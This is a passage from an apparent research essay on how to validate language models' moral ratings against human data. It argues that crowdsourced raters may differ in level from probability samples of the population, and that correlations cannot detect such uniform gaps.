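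This can't fully explain why GPT-4o-mini looked too extreme compared with Schröder and colleagues' Prolific raters. Those raters' item means range from −3.49 to 3.40. Stretching them to fill the whole scale would multiply their spread by 1.16 and raise the model's slope from 0.76 to 0.88, which is still below 1. So if the population's means are a linear function of the crowd's, the model is too extreme for the population as well.

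### Who rated the 464 scenarios

The human averages behind the well-known correlation of 0.95 come from five papers with quite different groups of raters. Dillion and colleagues did not describe these raters.

Mickelberg and colleagues' 400 Prolific raters were in the United States and aged 18 to 73, with an average age of 34, and about half were women. Their ratings cover at most 144 of the 464 scenarios, because 16 of the paper's 160 statements were used as examples in the prompt. Anything GPT-3.5 learned from the prompt about the level of human ratings therefore came from a crowd.

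Another group of scenarios comes from *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015). Clifford and colleagues recruited 616 people in three waves from a national online panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. They accepted only people aged 18 to 40, to match the participants in earlier brain-imaging studies, and took equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. About 30 people rated each vignette. The sample can't represent American adults because it includes nobody over 40, although Kirgis called it nationally representative. Its political balance may still bring it closer to the population than most crowds are.

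The third set of raters is harder to identify. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, whom the abstract describes as online participants and urban residents of 55 nationalities. Dillion and colleagues don't say which of these experiments supplied their scenarios, or who the raters were for the remaining two papers, Cook and Kuhn's on employees' misconduct outside work and Grizzard and colleagues' on fictional characters. Whoever those raters were, the pooled averages don't describe any single population.

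Effron's main finding was that people judged a wrong less harshly if they had already read the same description of it. Someone who takes many paid surveys may well have read a popular scenario before, and might rate it more leniently than a newcomer would. A crowd's average rating could therefore be more lenient than the population's. Effron did not compare crowds with the population, so this is only a reason to look for a gap.

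Seven of the wrongs in Clifford and colleagues' set also appear in the thirty-action data, so we can compare one model with two human samples. The Qualtrics raters scored wrongness from 0 to 4, so reversing the sign of their averages puts them on the lower half of the scale the Prolific raters used.

| Action | Qualtrics | Prolific | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending one's home with tax money | −3.8 | −3.09 | −3.88 |
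| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −3.6 | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon | −3.4 | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Copying answers in an exam | −3.4 | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Keeping a wife from leaving home | −3.3 | −3.00 | −3.98 |
| Eating pizza off a dead body | −3.2 | −2.82 | −4.00 |
| Whipping a pony | −2.9 | −1.96 | −3.58 |
| Average | −3.37 | −2.63 | −3.86 |

GPT-4o-mini is 1.23 points harsher than the Prolific raters and 0.49 points harsher than the Qualtrics raters. Mickelberg and colleagues' raters also judged two of the wrongs that the Qualtrics raters judged, bribing a landlord and faking a foul in soccer, and were again more lenient than the Qualtrics raters, by 0.7 and 1.1 points. Over all nine actions, the Qualtrics averages are 0.77 points lower than the Prolific averages but correlate 0.89 with them.

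This gap can't safely be attributed to differences between the participants, because the scale and the wording also differed, and either could have shifted the averages. The Qualtrics scale had no positive half and a label on every point, and its vignettes began with "You see" where the later versions had "Person X". Two Prolific samples that both used a scale from −4 to 4 agreed much more closely on some wrongs. Their average ratings were −3.55 and −3.49 for shaking the baby, and −3.56 and −3.35 for leaving children in a hot car.

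### Correlations above 0.93 in every subgroup

Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's correlation with people stayed above 0.93 among men, women and every age group. The model may represent all of these groups about equally well, but the same result could also occur if the groups' ratings differ in overall level.

Suppose women rate every action 0.6 points lower than men. If the model's ratings fall halfway between the two groups' ratings, they are 0.3 points too high for women and 0.3 points too low for men. If they match the men's ratings exactly, they are 0.6 points too high for women. The model's correlation with each group is the same in both cases.

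The figure also doesn't guarantee that men and women order the statements in nearly the same way. By the formula for r_mp, with the model now as the shared variable, two groups that each correlate 0.93 with the model could correlate as little as 0.73 with each other. Men and women are surely much closer than that, but showing it requires comparing them directly. Mickelberg and colleagues published their data, so anyone can calculate each group's average. With 205 women and 189 men, each statement has around 50 ratings from each group, which is enough to find a general difference in level.

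All of these groups also come from one crowd. Women on Prolific may differ from women who would never sign up for it, and splitting the sample can't show whether they do. In the same article, Dillion and colleagues cite evidence that most language models fail to capture the views of Americans over 65 and of the highly religious. Religion was not one of the splits. The average age was 34 with a standard deviation of 12, so even the oldest group probably included few people over 65.

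### Crowds compared with probability samples

Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, such as a list of postal addresses. In several studies, researchers have asked a probability sample and a crowd the same questions.

*Comparing Data Characteristics and Results of an Online Factorial Survey*, by Weinberg, Freese and McElhattan (2014), is the study closest in method to moral ratings. They ran three vignette experiments on both Mechanical Turk and a panel that the company Knowledge Networks had recruited by random sampling. The two samples differed most in age. The experimental results were very similar, especially after adjustment for demographic differences, and the Mechanical Turk data were of slightly better quality.

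This is reassuring for researchers who run experiments on a crowd, but it doesn't show whether the crowd's average ratings match the population's. In a factorial survey, researchers vary the details of a story and estimate how much each detail changes people's answers. If the crowd rates every version half a point lower than the population does, the half point cancels when researchers subtract one version's rating from another's. Two samples can therefore give the same experimental effects but different averages.

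A later comparison of the same two platforms did look at averages, but for health rather than morals. In 2021, researchers surveyed 6,750 Mechanical Turk workers, and in 2022 they gave nearly the same survey to 4,134 members of the random panel, by then called KnowledgePanel. The survey listed two invented illnesses among the real ones. Of the Mechanical Turk workers, 14.4% claimed to have had at least one invented illness, compared with 0.5% of the panel members. The researchers removed these people and then weighted both samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that each sample matched the population in age, gender, race, education, income and region.

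| | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk, weighted | KnowledgePanel, weighted | National estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 8% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 66% | 34% | 35% | 35% |
| Anxiety symptoms (score) | 54 | 52 | 49 | 50 |
| Ever diagnosed with depression | 35% | 29% | 20% | 18% |

Weighting almost completely corrected the crowd's age and education figures. It also improved the scores for symptoms and daily functioning, which on the whole ended up closer to the national averages than KnowledgePanel's did. Depression diagnoses remained far too common. Anxiety diagnoses were too rare in the weighted crowd, at 26% against a national estimate of 34%, but this was still closer than the 21% in KnowledgePanel, which is a probability sample.

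The weighting relied on very few people for some groups. Only 18 of the remaining 5,775 Mechanical Turk workers had not finished high school, and after weighting they counted as 540. Each of them counted as 30 people, while no one in the KnowledgePanel sample counted as more than 2.8. A crowd of 400 with the same makeup would include about one person without a high school diploma, who would have to represent everyone in that group.

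Relationships between the answers matched more closely across the two samples than the levels of the answers did, as we would expect from the thought experiment. Across 137 correlations, such as the one between fatigue and pain, the two samples differed by 0.06 on average. Education was the exception. Its 17 correlations with other measures differed by 0.15 on average, and more than half had opposite signs in the two samples.

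After weighting, the samples' anxiety scores still differed by about 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The same relative gap in moral ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.8, would be about half a point. Anxiety is a different measure from moral opinion, and the surveys were run at different stages of the pandemic, but the result makes a half-point gap in the level of moral ratings seem more plausible.

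Official records allow a stricter test because they show which sample is wrong. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compares three probability panels and three opt-in samples, which people join by choice, with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data. After weighting, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points on average and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points.

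The probability panels had an error of their own, overstating turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Pew Research Center had found earlier that people who are active in civic life are more likely to join its panel. Such people may also judge a broken promise or a neglected duty more severely than their neighbors do, which would bias a population reference for moral ratings too. Nobody could measure that bias the way Pew did, because no official record gives the true average opinion of queue-jumping.

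None of these comparisons includes a language model. Dillion, Schröder and their colleagues compared models with only one human average for each item and wording. No published study seems to have had a crowd, a probability sample and a model all rate the same moral items, though one may exist.

### A design with all three sources

In such a study, a crowd, a probability sample and a model would rate the same actions, described in the same words, on the same scale with the same labels. Both groups of people would answer online within the same few weeks and face the same attention checks. The researchers would then compare the model's ratings with each group's, and the two groups' ratings with each other.

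The model should rate the actions without examples in the prompt, because example ratings taken from the crowd would pull the model toward the crowd's level and bias the comparison. To learn how much examples matter, the researchers could add one run with examples from the crowd and another with examples from the population.

The next table shows why a correlation is not enough for this comparison. The figures are for a hypothetical model that matches the crowd perfectly, with item means that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2.9. Each row gives one way the population might differ from the crowd and compares the model with that population. The slope and intercept are those of the calibration line.

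| Population's ratings | Correlation | Mean difference | Slope | Intercept | Spread of remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the crowd's | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 0.5 higher | 1.00 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All 20% closer to zero | 1.00 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher on some, lower on others (SD 0.5) | 0.985 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A real model will also differ from the crowd, and differences in level simply add up:

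model − population = (model − crowd) + (crowd − population)

GPT-4o-mini rated the 14 bad actions 1.11 points lower than its crowd did. If the population is half a point more lenient than that crowd, the model is 1.61 points too harsh for the population. If the population is half a point harsher, the model is 0.61 points too harsh. Correlations can't be added this way, so the earlier calculation could give only a range.

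The addition also makes the design more affordable. Once researchers know the average gap between a crowd and the population on a set of actions, they can adjust the level of every model tested against that crowd without running the models again. They can estimate this gap without having the population rate every action. If the gap varies across actions with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 30 scenarios drawn at random from the 464 would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.2 points, given plenty of raters. Cost is an obstacle to sampling the population. In the health study, fees and payments came to about $27,000 for Mechanical Turk and $236,000 for KnowledgePanel.

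Measuring the gap between crowd and population ratings takes more raters for a single action than for the average across actions. With 100 people per action in each sample and a standard deviation of 1.8, the margin of error for the gap on one action is about 0.5 points, as large as the gap itself. With 400 people it is 0.25. Researchers should also subtract the variance due to sampling error before concluding that crowd and population disagree about particular actions.

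### Whether the two references differ much

A defender of crowd samples could reply that this concern is unfounded because crowds and the population probably agree on most moral questions. There are good reasons to think they do. People everywhere condemn shaking a baby. Mickelberg and colleagues' raters gave −3.78 to pushing an amputee in front of a train, and a harsher population could rate it at most 0.22 points lower because the scale ends at −4.

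The makeup of crowds is also less of a problem than it may appear. Thompson and Pickett (2020) note that crowdsourced and opt-in samples tend to have too many white people, liberals, women, graduates and young people. But a group that is overrepresented moves the average only as far as its views differ from everyone else's:

shift = difference in the group's share × difference in average rating

Graduates made up 66% of the Mechanical Turk workers in the health survey and 35% of the population, a difference of 31 percentage points. If graduates rate an action 0.3 points higher than other people do, having more graduates raises the crowd's average by only 0.09 points. The two groups would have to differ by 1.6 points to shift the average by half a point. Several such biases could add up or partly cancel, but a half-point shift on every action would be surprising if demographics were the only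 cause.

*Demographic and Political Composition of MTurk* supports this view. It compares Mechanical Turk workers with respondents to the 2012 American National Election Studies, a major academic survey of voters. The two groups differed significantly on nearly everything, but most of the differences shrank considerably after controlling for easily measured traits. Weighting on those traits should therefore remove much of the gap, though it doesn't always. Mechanical Turk workers knew far more science than respondents to the 2012 General Social Survey, even after researchers accounted for demographic differences. People who choose to do online tasks may differ from others of the same age and education, and weighting by age and education can't correct for that.

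Evidence from moral psychology also suggests that groups differ less than their political arguments imply. Blumenau and Lauderdale asked survey respondents in Britain and the United States to compare pairs of moral violations. They argue that liberals and conservatives can rate abstract principles differently without having fundamentally different moral intuitions. If so, an excess of liberals in a crowd should hardly matter.

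But comparisons between pairs contain no information about level. Blumenau and Lauderdale used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which in its basic form gives each violation i a severity a_i and sets the chance that people call i worse than j at

P(i worse than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(a_j − a_i))

Adding the same amount to every severity does not change these chances. Liberals and conservatives could always agree on which of two acts is worse and still disagree about how bad both are. So the reply rests partly on evidence that, like a correlation between a model and people, cannot detect a uniform difference in severity.

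The reply is probably right about atrocities and other actions on which the main social groups agree. It is less convincing for actions in the middle of the scale, where ratings have room to differ and people do disagree. Mickelberg and colleagues' raters gave burning the national flag an average of −1.37, with a standard deviation of 1.70, and an older or more conservative sample could easily be harsher. Existing collections contain few items of this kind. Clifford and colleagues avoided overtly political content, and kept a vignette only if at least 60% of raters agreed on which moral concern it violated. A small study of flag burning and similar actions would therefore be a good way to look for a gap, although the average gap on those items would probably overstate the gap on the rest.
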